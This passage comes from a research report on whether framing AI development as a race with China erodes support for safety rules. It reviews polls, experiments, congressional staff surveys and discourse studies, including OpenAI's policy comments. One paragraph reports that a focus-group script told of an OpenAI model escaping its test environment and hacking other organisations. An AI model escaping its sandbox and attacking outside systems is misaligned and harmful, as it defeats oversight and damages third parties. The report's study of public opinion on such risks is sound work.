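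People do care what other countries do, though. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve had people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States choose between possible treaties, and people were more likely to choose a treaty that more countries had joined. The two findings are compatible, because someone can prefer an agreement that includes everyone and still want her own country to act when there isn't one.

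If opinion on AI works in the same way, the argument that China won't regulate should reduce public support for a safety law less than the law's opponents expect. The comparison is too favorable to AI regulation in one important respect. A country that cuts emissions alone pays more for energy and perhaps loses some factories, but nobody tells its citizens that they will be enslaved as a result. The climate experiments test whether people refuse to act because others aren't doing their share. The race argument also appeals to fear of a rival, and Horowitz's experiments suggest that this fear does influence people. Opinion on an AI law probably depends on whether the law makes people think of others not doing their share or of a dangerous rival. A duty to report accidents seems closer to the climate case, while a cap on the most capable systems, including military ones, is closer to the weapons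 case.

### What people choose when safety competes with innovation

The largest recent experiment on AI regulation tested how people weigh safety against innovation, without mentioning China or a race. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one influences people's choices.

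Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points that was roughly four times the gap on either of the other features. Americans, Germans and Britons were among those who preferred safety most strongly. The preference was weaker in China and could have been due to chance.

If people in a country competing for the lead generally put speed first, Americans should have shown less interest in safety than Germans did. But the wording also matters, because "strengthening technological innovation" sounds pleasant and optional, and a person might readily give it up while refusing to "fall behind China".

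The results on international rules look more like an effect of competition. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and the Chinese preferred national rules, while people in the other five countries preferred international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this to the United States and China being the dominant AI powers. With only two such countries in the sample, many other differences could explain the pattern.

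The part of the experiment about warfare comes closest to the race argument. Before choosing, people read about the risks of military AI and its benefits, including advantage on the battlefield. They still preferred safety to innovation by a similar margin, and across the seven countries combined, they preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for workplaces or policing. Because Lundgren and Tallberg gave everyone this introduction, they can't say how people would have chosen without it.

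### Recent tests of political messages

Campaigners and pollsters have studied the race argument more directly, usually with weaker methods. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. Participants used dials to register their reactions while listening to one script in favour of safety rules and another that was optimistic about technology. Whether or not they worried about catastrophes, they supported six measures, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reporting. Conservatives accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation" in general.

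Some conservative men in these groups raised the race argument, worrying that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, as a player in an assurance game would. Some liberals had a different doubt about whether regulation could work. They expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

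Between the two rounds, Engagious replaced warnings from AI executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. Liberals had found the executives fairly convincing, but conservatives hadn't. Engagious reports that the new story had a sizable persuasive effect. Focus groups are a poor way to measure how common a view is, though they are useful for learning how people reason. The two scripts were also heard by different people, who weren't randomly assigned, and news about AI between the rounds could account for some of the change.

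In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. In the national sample, 35% of voters agreed with David Sacks's statement that America should "do everything we can to help our companies win" and clear away red tape, 21% disagreed, and more than two in five did neither. 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against the working man.

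On this evidence, the argument for winning by deregulating is only moderately popular, though it did better than the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, on which voters split almost evenly. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws. The Sacks quotation combines winning, cutting red tape and building data centres, so someone might disagree with it because they don't want a data centre nearby. Agreement with a slogan also doesn't show whether hearing it changes anyone's mind about a law.

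America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, claims that the threat of China leading the world in AI "can soften support for restrictions" at home. It found that a plurality of Americans thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to their safety than rapid development in the United States. But a person can fear China more than American AI companies and still want strict rules for those companies. The project also found that only a minority favoured rapid development.

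Other polls state the trade-off in the question. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority chose stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead. Such a poll measures opinion after people have heard the race argument, but without a comparison group that didn't hear it, it can't show whether support would otherwise have been higher.

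### Asking what could work

Nearly all of these studies measure what people want. Researchers have asked much less often whether people believe a law could work.

GovAI's 2018 survey included a question about one kind of feasibility, whether the United States and China could cooperate on AI problems. Each of the Americans surveyed estimated how likely this was for three of five problems. The average estimate ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48% for making AI systems act in line with human values. These estimates roughly correspond to p in the models of two states deciding whether to regulate, but p concerns what the other state will do, and a person might think that two countries *can* cooperate without expecting them to. Comparing estimates from people who had and hadn't read about an arms race would directly test whether race talk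 lowers trust.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, asked 42 members of a LessWrong Telegram channel to estimate the chances of four cooperative actions by the United States and China. About half of them first had to imagine being president and learning that China had achieved an AI breakthrough. As the title suggests, this scenario may have raised their estimates, which is the opposite of what critics of race talk would predict. One possible explanation is that a frightening crisis can make agreement look more urgent. But if individual estimates typically vary by 25 percentage points around the average, groups of 21 could differ by 15 points through luck alone. The channel's members have also probably thought about AI far more than most voters.

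FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) contains better questions about feasibility. It describes experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. The messages were about bias in AI, so the results don't show how the race argument affects opinion. But participants also said whether they were optimistic that the government would pass laws to reduce bias, whether it was realistic to believe that the government could reduce it, and whether they were confident that the government could create effective policies. With a few changes, these questions would separate the belief that a safety law could pass from the belief that it would work. A researcher studying the race argument would also need to ask whether the country could accept the law's effect on its competitive position.

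If 70% of people who hadn't heard the race argument supported a law, and 65% of those who had heard it did, an experiment would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zhang and Dafoe had about 500 in each. Studies of that size can easily miss an effect big enough to decide a close vote.

It would also help to test the effects of competition and hostility separately. *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, a registered plan for an experiment with 2,400 people, does this for views on privacy. Some participants read about technological competition between the United States and China, while others read about American policies that harm China. In an AI version, one group might read that China is close behind and another that China is dangerous. If only the second message reduced support for a safety law, the drop would be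 due to fear of China, and calling the contest a race would have little effect of its own.

Legislators are harder to study, but Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). They found that stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did. A similar study could vary whether the email mentioned a race and record whether the legislator asked for a draft bill.

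Results from the public may also apply to political elites better than they seem to. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments on the two groups in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) and found that scholars tend to exaggerate the differences in how they make decisions. There is some sign of a gap on AI, though. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Most legislators belong to that group. They also hear from lobbyists and intelligence officials, whose version of the race argument is probably more detailed and alarming than a paragraph in a survey.

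## Polls on safety rules and competition with China

Polls show that many people in the United States want the country to lead in AI and also support safety rules for it. If the race argument made such rules unacceptable to the public, people who want the country to lead should be reluctant to regulate AI. However, polls can't show what caused anyone's opinion.

### How much Americans care about leading

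RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was just as high. RAND concluded that the public shared the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win.

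The same survey also asked about oversight, but RAND included no question on regulation in that report, so a reader could easily take the result as support for a hands-off policy. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% gave a score of 6 or higher to the importance of having the most capable AI systems "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". Almost half chose 10. Since 72% gave high scores to leadership, at least half of the sample must have given high scores to both leadership and oversight. However, the oversight question doesn't mention any drawbacks and gives a non-profit organization as one example of an overseer, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean support for binding law.

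RAND's 72% also includes everyone who answered above the middle of the scale. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% thought it mattered little or not at all. Although 43% is well below 72%, the two surveys may have found about the same level of strong concern, because only about 44% of RAND's sample chose 9 or 10.

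The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Slightly under half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

Few Americans think their country leads China in AI. In Pew's survey, 12% thought the United States was more advanced, 36% thought China was, and a third weren't sure. The best available estimates put American models several months ahead. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade.

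### When people have to choose

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed. The oldest poll, which TIME reported in 2024, is from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path". Change Research, which published *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), works mainly for progressive clients. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a survey that Gallup worked on with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Democratic and Republican pollsters jointly ran the survey in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

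| Poll | People surveyed | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute in TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | "Taking a careful controlled approach" by preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use | Moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
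| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | "Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this increases AI risk | 62% to 20% |
| Gallup in Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this means reducing those rules | 80% to 9% |
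| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, to manage potential risks to the US | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |

Gallup's survey shows most clearly that people can see AI development as a race, want their country to lead it, and still want rules. In that survey, 80% wanted to keep the rules, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Even if these groups overlapped as little as possible, 44% of Americans would have held all three views.

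About 80% of respondents favored caution over speed in both the Gallup and Fox polls, although only Fox's trade-off question mentioned China. A larger share chose speed in the Fox poll, but Gallup's respondents could say they were unsure, and 11% did. The comparison is only rough, because the polls also differed in their samples and in the rest of their wording.

Respondents to these four questions did not have to accept that China would take the lead. Someone who chooses "a careful approach" may expect the United States to stay ahead anyway. Change Research came closest to presenting that tradeoff in its April 3–7, 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority of whom chose stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. Republicans supported regulation less than other voters did, but more of them favored it than opposed it, even with that risk. A year earlier, 65% of voters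 had told the firm that it was worthwhile to try to keep the lead over China.

Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported for Semafor that guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. This is weaker evidence because comparing the popularity of two goals doesn't show which one people would give up. The survey's sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

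CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) shows how hard these views can be to interpret. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that September, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also tended to want AI development to slow down. They may want both countries to slow down while America stays ahead. Or they may not have considered how the two goals conflict, and having to choose between them could change their minds.

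### How wording and sponsorship matter

Few people would say they oppose a careful approach. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 question, the careful approach also meant keeping dangerous tools from foreign adversaries, so even a committed national security hawk could choose it. Gallup used the word "maintaining", which suggests that rules already exist and that removing them would be a risk, although the United States had no comprehensive AI law.

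The institute's 2024 poll also included a question in which both options treated AI as a contest. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The cautious option still led, but with 50% of voters instead of 75%.

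The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) measures the effect of wording more clearly. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. In another pair of questions, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one without AI rules, but only 38% supported the same ban when the alternative was one with safeguards.

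A poll's sponsor can also get an answer that helps its case by choosing what to ask. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) mentions a poll for TechNet, a technology industry group, in which most voters worried about China overtaking the United States and preferred a national framework to one dominated by the states. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, and half would let them act until Congress does. A voter can want a national law and still let states regulate in the meantime, so the two results are compatible. But each side in the debate over preempting state laws can quote the poll that favors it.

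Sponsorship probably doesn't explain why majorities favour safety rules. Schmidt's think tank aims to strengthen the United States in technological competition, yet the survey it sponsored found 80% support for keeping such rules. Sponsorship could explain some of the differences in the size of those majorities.

The University of Maryland's survey, also described by RCR Wireless, gave people a better chance to consider objections. The university's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 and showed them arguments for and against each proposal. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against testing requirements convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). Even so, 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test, so at least 38% supported the test despite finding an argument against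 it convincing.

That is good evidence that people can still support a rule after hearing a plausible objection to it. But the proposals covered AI used for decisions in areas such as healthcare, banking and hiring, where the harm is mostly domestic and competition with China matters least. The same objection might persuade more people if the proposal were a cap on frontier AI.

### Agreements with other countries

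Americans agree less about international rules. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026. Voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%, but split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

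More specific proposals have received more support. In 2024, the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters, again giving them briefings and arguments on both sides, and they favoured an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. These voters had heard what the agency would do, whereas "coordination" could mean many different things.

Sargent and colleagues found that multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular of the named options for managing advanced AI, though the most common single answer was "none of the above". People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. The question asked whom people would trust to "manage and operate" AI systems, and a person might want an international body to inspect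 a company's models without wanting it to run them.

### Opinion in China

The claim that China would never accept limits is mainly about its government, but Chinese opinion provides some evidence of whether the public there would resist rules. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious. Many graduates of these universities go on to influential careers.

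Eighty percent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, but 85% still wanted the government to regulate it, and 6% were opposed. About 61% rejected the claim that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% accepted it. But more students opposed than supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, by 43% to 35%.

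Corvino and Li compare this with a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing. About 91% of its Chinese respondents supported making an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for every large model used in social services. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% supported a pause on all research into large models. In both China and the United States, safety rules in general are much more popular than measures that stop development. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, American voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

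Chinese respondents may not feel free to criticize official policy. Corvino and Li promised the students anonymity but collected their WeChat IDs to pay them, and they point out that the government favours both regulation and cooperation. The students said cooperation was necessary but did not say they expected it to happen. Their answers suggest that people in China, too, can hold national ambitions and support regulation, but they reveal little about which agreements the government would sign.

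### Whether anyone can control AI

Direct polling on whether people think AI's course is inevitable is hard to find, and the nearest substitute is a question about confidence in government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Many people who want rules therefore probably doubt they would work.

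Competition with China doesn't seem to explain that doubt. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Republicans care more about winning the race, so their confidence should have fallen if the race argument were making regulation look hopeless. The simplest explanation is that a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House.

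People also distinguish between stopping AI and controlling it. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that stopping AI development is "not seen as an option". A later poll by his institute found 86% support for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems. Neither his remark nor the poll shows whether voters think control is achievable. The Los Angeles Times quoted Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", but he could feel powerless himself and still want the government to act.

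### What officials and congressional staff expect

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. But 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they probably wouldn't have to make any in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues asked which policies would benefit the country but didn't ask whether those policies could pass.

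According to HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*, 86% of congressional aides who responded to a Capitol Pulse survey thought the government, rather than private industry, should regulate AI, including 77% of Republican aides. Yet in a separate April survey of senior staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, compared with 43% for online protections for children.

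That 11% is the most direct measure of perceived feasibility in any of these polls, but it doesn't measure the feasibility of safety duties alone. The framework that the White House requested from Congress in March would also override state laws. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that Capitol Pulse found little support for purely federal control and that 57% of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules. Only 5% of Democratic staff expected the framework to pass, compared with 18% of Republicans, perhaps because Democrats knew that their party would resist overriding state laws.

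Congress was also short of time. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) blames the long odds partly on the approaching midterm elections and an agenda that included the Iran war and government funding. Those pressures could make staff pessimistic even if they weren't thinking about China.

Lobbyists' expectations fit the race explanation a little better. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026), 21% of 173 lobbying leaders thought Congress was likely to pass AI standards, but 42% thought it was likely to pass export controls on AI chips. Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to oppose those controls, so corporate opposition alone doesn't easily explain the gap. But chip controls already existed, and extending a policy is easier than creating one.

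An earlier Punchbowl News survey of congressional staff, apparently from 2023, found a similar gap. Only 13% expected a law regulating AI that year, while 43% expected one on competition with China. Staff therefore had low expectations of AI regulation before the Trump administration's "Winning the Race" plan, but technology companies had already begun warning Congress about China.

### Popular rules that few expect to pass

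An AI Policy Institute poll found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Commenting on the poll in 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted a "divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion," according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Three years later, there is still a gap between what voters want and what Congress is likely to do, but elite opposition to regulation doesn't fully explain it. Most congressional aides support some government role, but very few expect a federal framework to pass.

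Party politics explains some of this. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that most Democrats now want more guardrails, while most Republicans prefer a hands-off approach. But the AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points between Republican and Democratic voters on its main safety questions. Republican legislators could therefore support some safety rules without losing most of their voters, unless those voters changed their minds after party leaders called the rules a gift to China.

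A large majority in a poll may also put little pressure on a legislator. A voter can tell a pollster that AI regulation is urgent and still vote on the cost of living. An AI company facing a new legal duty has much stronger reasons than that voter to keep lobbying, so a popular rule could fail even if nobody saw AI development as a race.

Punchbowl's figures show what aides expected, but not whether they expected it because of China, the calendar, party leaders or company opposition. The figures also don't show whether the aides were describing a real obstacle or helping to create one.

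## Studies of what officials and companies say

Congressional aides expect little AI legislation, but surveys of their expectations don't record their reasons. Speeches, testimony and strategy papers contain the reasons people give in public. Several researchers have collected such texts and coded them, sorting passages into categories under written rules. They have learned a lot about who describes AI development as a race and what those speakers want, but much less about whether describing it that way changes any decision.

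### How common the race is

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published an early, large count of articles that frame AI development as a competition. For *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles with this framing grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell.

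To take invented figures, if such articles went from 40 out of 100 to 200 out of 1,000, their number would be five times as large but their share would have halved. A critic of race talk could cite the rise in number, and a sceptic could cite the fall in share. The count also ended before ChatGPT was released and the Trump administration published its Action Plan.

In *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Daniel Stone compared the metaphors different groups use for AI. He gathered 300,000 words from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of this came from committee meetings, where civil servants, companies, campaigners and academics speak to legislators, and he added social media comments from the public. He sorted the metaphors into 22 "narrative frames", of which four dominated: building, war, journey and "journey-race", a journey with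 rivals and a prize.

Company speakers consistently described AI development as a race. Civil servants preferred to describe it simply as a journey ("we're on the path"), while campaigners and academics used a jumble of metaphors, including war. Stone thinks legislators believe officials and companies agree, because both talk about moving forward and only the companies name a destination. He also thinks the campaigners' war metaphors backfire because they make people look for an enemy, and people find a foreign state the most believable one and end up supporting their own country's technology companies.

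He didn't test this on anyone. He presented his findings in a talk without frequency tables, so the size of the differences between groups is unclear. He also offers advice on framing to people who work on AI policy. As evidence that metaphors change minds, he cites a Stanford experiment in which people who read about crime as a beast favoured policing, while those who read about it as a virus leaned towards social reform. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2014, added a version without any metaphor, and found that the metaphors made no difference.

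Stone's "race frame" also covers more than race framing as this report uses the term. His first example is Dario Amodei telling senators that "as companies race to be the first", testing and auditing should happen at regular checkpoints. Amodei used the metaphor to ask for rules, and the rivals he described were companies.

### National strategies

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, in *Talking AI into Being* (2022), compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments argued in much the same way that AI is coming whatever anyone does, that it will upend society, that other countries are competing for it, and that national leaders must therefore step in. But they promised widely different futures. A similar, earlier comparison, *Global AI race* (2018), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, found that France, the United States and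 China all counted on AI to solve problems in almost any field.

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help to lock in the future they describe by spending heavily on it. This can make their claims self-fulfilling, but the governments' strategies described AI itself as inevitable, not AI without rules. France and Germany both described AI this way and later became subject to the EU's AI Act, although both had tried to soften its rules for general-purpose models. A government can evidently believe that AI is unstoppable and that rivals are pursuing it, and still end up with binding law.

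A group of German political scientists has looked more closely at how the great powers describe each other. Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023), in *Narratives of “Tech Wars”*, set out their method. They treat each government document as a story with a setting, characters and a plot:

- The setting includes whether the document presents world politics as confrontational, competitive or cooperative, and AI as mainly an economic or a security matter.
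- The characters are the other powers and the motives that the document gives them.
- The plot is what the government wants from AI and how it plans to get it, including through regulation.

All three researchers read the same three documents, one from each power, and revised their categories, then repeated this with three more documents before coding the rest. Explicit mentions of the other powers were "often few and far between", so they also coded vaguer words such as "competitors" and used the context to work out which power the writer meant. Some of the rivalry they found in official documents therefore depends on their interpretation.

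Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) think the documents they studied in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* reinforce expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China, with the EU closer to a bystander that hopes to lead on norms and standards.

A 2025 article that Lambach wrote with Stefka Schmid, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter sounds less alarmed. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a summary by their research group PEASEC, describes a "geopolitical innovation race" in which governments mix economic, security and status motives and rarely use the opportunities they have to cooperate across borders. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) add in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* that the arms-race metaphor distorts how AI actually develops.

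The two articles differ mainly in emphasis, and both raise the possibility that states compete partly for prestige. This would make the race harder to regulate than a contest over military power, because a safety rule that did not reduce a country's security could still look like a loss if it let a rival announce the better model first.

### Six Senate hearings

Six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, provide some of the best material on perceived feasibility. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) groups statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three came up often: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that upholds American values. Leach calls the last theme "AI nationalism". The paper gives examples of each theme but doesn't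 report how often each appeared.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." This drops a pause from discussion before anyone has estimated its drawbacks, as the theory of outside constraints predicts. But Blumenthal gave a reason other than China. He compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around, a shortage that senators can fix.

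Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Senator Richard Blumenthal to think that laws to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen. Blumenthal had also ruled out a pause. Yet in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed one of the stricter binding rules on offer, under which an independent body would license the developers of advanced models.

The AI nationalism theme combines several arguments. William Dally of Nvidia spoke of preserving the American lead, which is an argument about a race. Rijul Gupta, who runs a firm that detects deepfakes, warned senators against copying China's style of regulation, which is an argument about values. Sam Altman asked senators to spare small companies and open-source researchers, which doesn't involve a foreign rival.

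Leach also argues that senators adopted these ideas from industry witnesses, but the order of her examples doesn't support this. At the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified, Senator Cory Booker said that the genie couldn't go back in the bottle, and Senator Chris Coons worried about "the Chinese system". Dally used the genie image later, at the third hearing. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere.

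The hearings may also have been less one-sided than Leach suggests. She counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but says elsewhere that 21 people testified. Her industry list includes Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics who have pressed for strict rules.

### Who promotes the race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a working paper from May 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). His essay *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The reasoning, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025),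 is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the companies racing to AGI are mostly American ones competing with each other.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" is too strong for the whole idea of an AI race. China's 2017 plan referred to international competition and first-mover advantage, and Bareis and Katzenbach found the same theme in all four countries they studied. His claim is better supported if it covers only a race to superintelligence that someone wins permanently.

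Scholars disagree about which Americans are responsible for the race narrative. In their literature review for *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks attribute most of it to securitisation, in which officials and commentators turn an issue into a matter of national security. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* puts more weight on companies, which gain government patronage from the arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat they stood to gain from. The Air Force's high estimates during the missile gap are an example.

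Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have since traced how companies used the China argument. Transformer previewed their study in May 2026 and called it forthcoming, but a published version is hard to find. The preview is a history based on examples, without a defined sample or coding rules, so readers can't tell from it how typical those examples are.

Many of the examples concern money. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Both firms won large Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

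Scale's $249 million defence deal dates from 2022, a year before Wang's testimony, so the testimony can't have won it. The war in Ukraine and general progress in AI also gave the Pentagon reasons to spend more.

In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that whatever Biden's officials said in public about ethics, misinformation and jobs, every background conversation came back to China. The officials pressed the China argument harder when they weren't explaining policy to voters, which suggests they believed it, although they were still talking to journalists.

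In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney focuses on why Americans find China so easy to fear as a rival. She connects talk of an AI arms race with old racist fears of a "Yellow Peril" from Asia and with Samuel Huntington's idea of a clash of civilizations. If she is right, the race framing persuades people partly for reasons unrelated to chips or timelines. Someone who thinks the Chinese are hostile by nature will see almost no chance of Chinese restraint, whatever China does.

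At the first hearing, Coons went from "the Chinese" to the Communist Party within a sentence, which is the sort of language she means. But people can distrust China's government for ordinary reasons, such as censorship and industrial espionage, and a close reading can't measure how much of the distrust is racial. The Justice Department found the two kinds of distrust hard to separate. It ended its China Initiative against economic espionage in 2022, after critics said the programme treated researchers of Chinese descent as suspects.

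### One company's requests

OpenAI's March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan show that competition with China can be used to argue for a range of requests. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into all five of its policy proposals.

| Subject | What OpenAI wanted | How it used China |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Relief from state AI laws for companies in a voluntary federal partnership | State laws would burden American developers and help Chinese ones |
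| Exports | No advanced chips for China, and a push to sell American AI to countries that commit to democratic principles | Other countries should build on American technology, not Chinese |
| Copyright | Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers would use the data anyway |
| Infrastructure | Faster building of data centres and power supply, with public help | China's government can direct resources wherever it likes |
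| Government use | Easier access to AI tools for federal agencies | The United States shouldn't fall behind China in adopting AI |

OpenAI made the boldest version of the argument about copyright, writing that if Chinese developers had unfettered data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over whether it covered training. Transformer describes the proposal as rolling back copyright restrictions, while OpenAI presented it as keeping a freedom that American law already gave. Either way, OpenAI was using the race to argue against having to pay writers for licenses, which would cost it a great deal of money.

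Only the first proposal concerns safety rules. In others, OpenAI wanted the government to do more, by helping to build infrastructure, using more AI and enforcing export law against China. OpenAI was therefore using the China argument to resist duties on itself and to seek government help, rather than to oppose state action in general. All five proposals could have been good for its business even if China had no AI industry.

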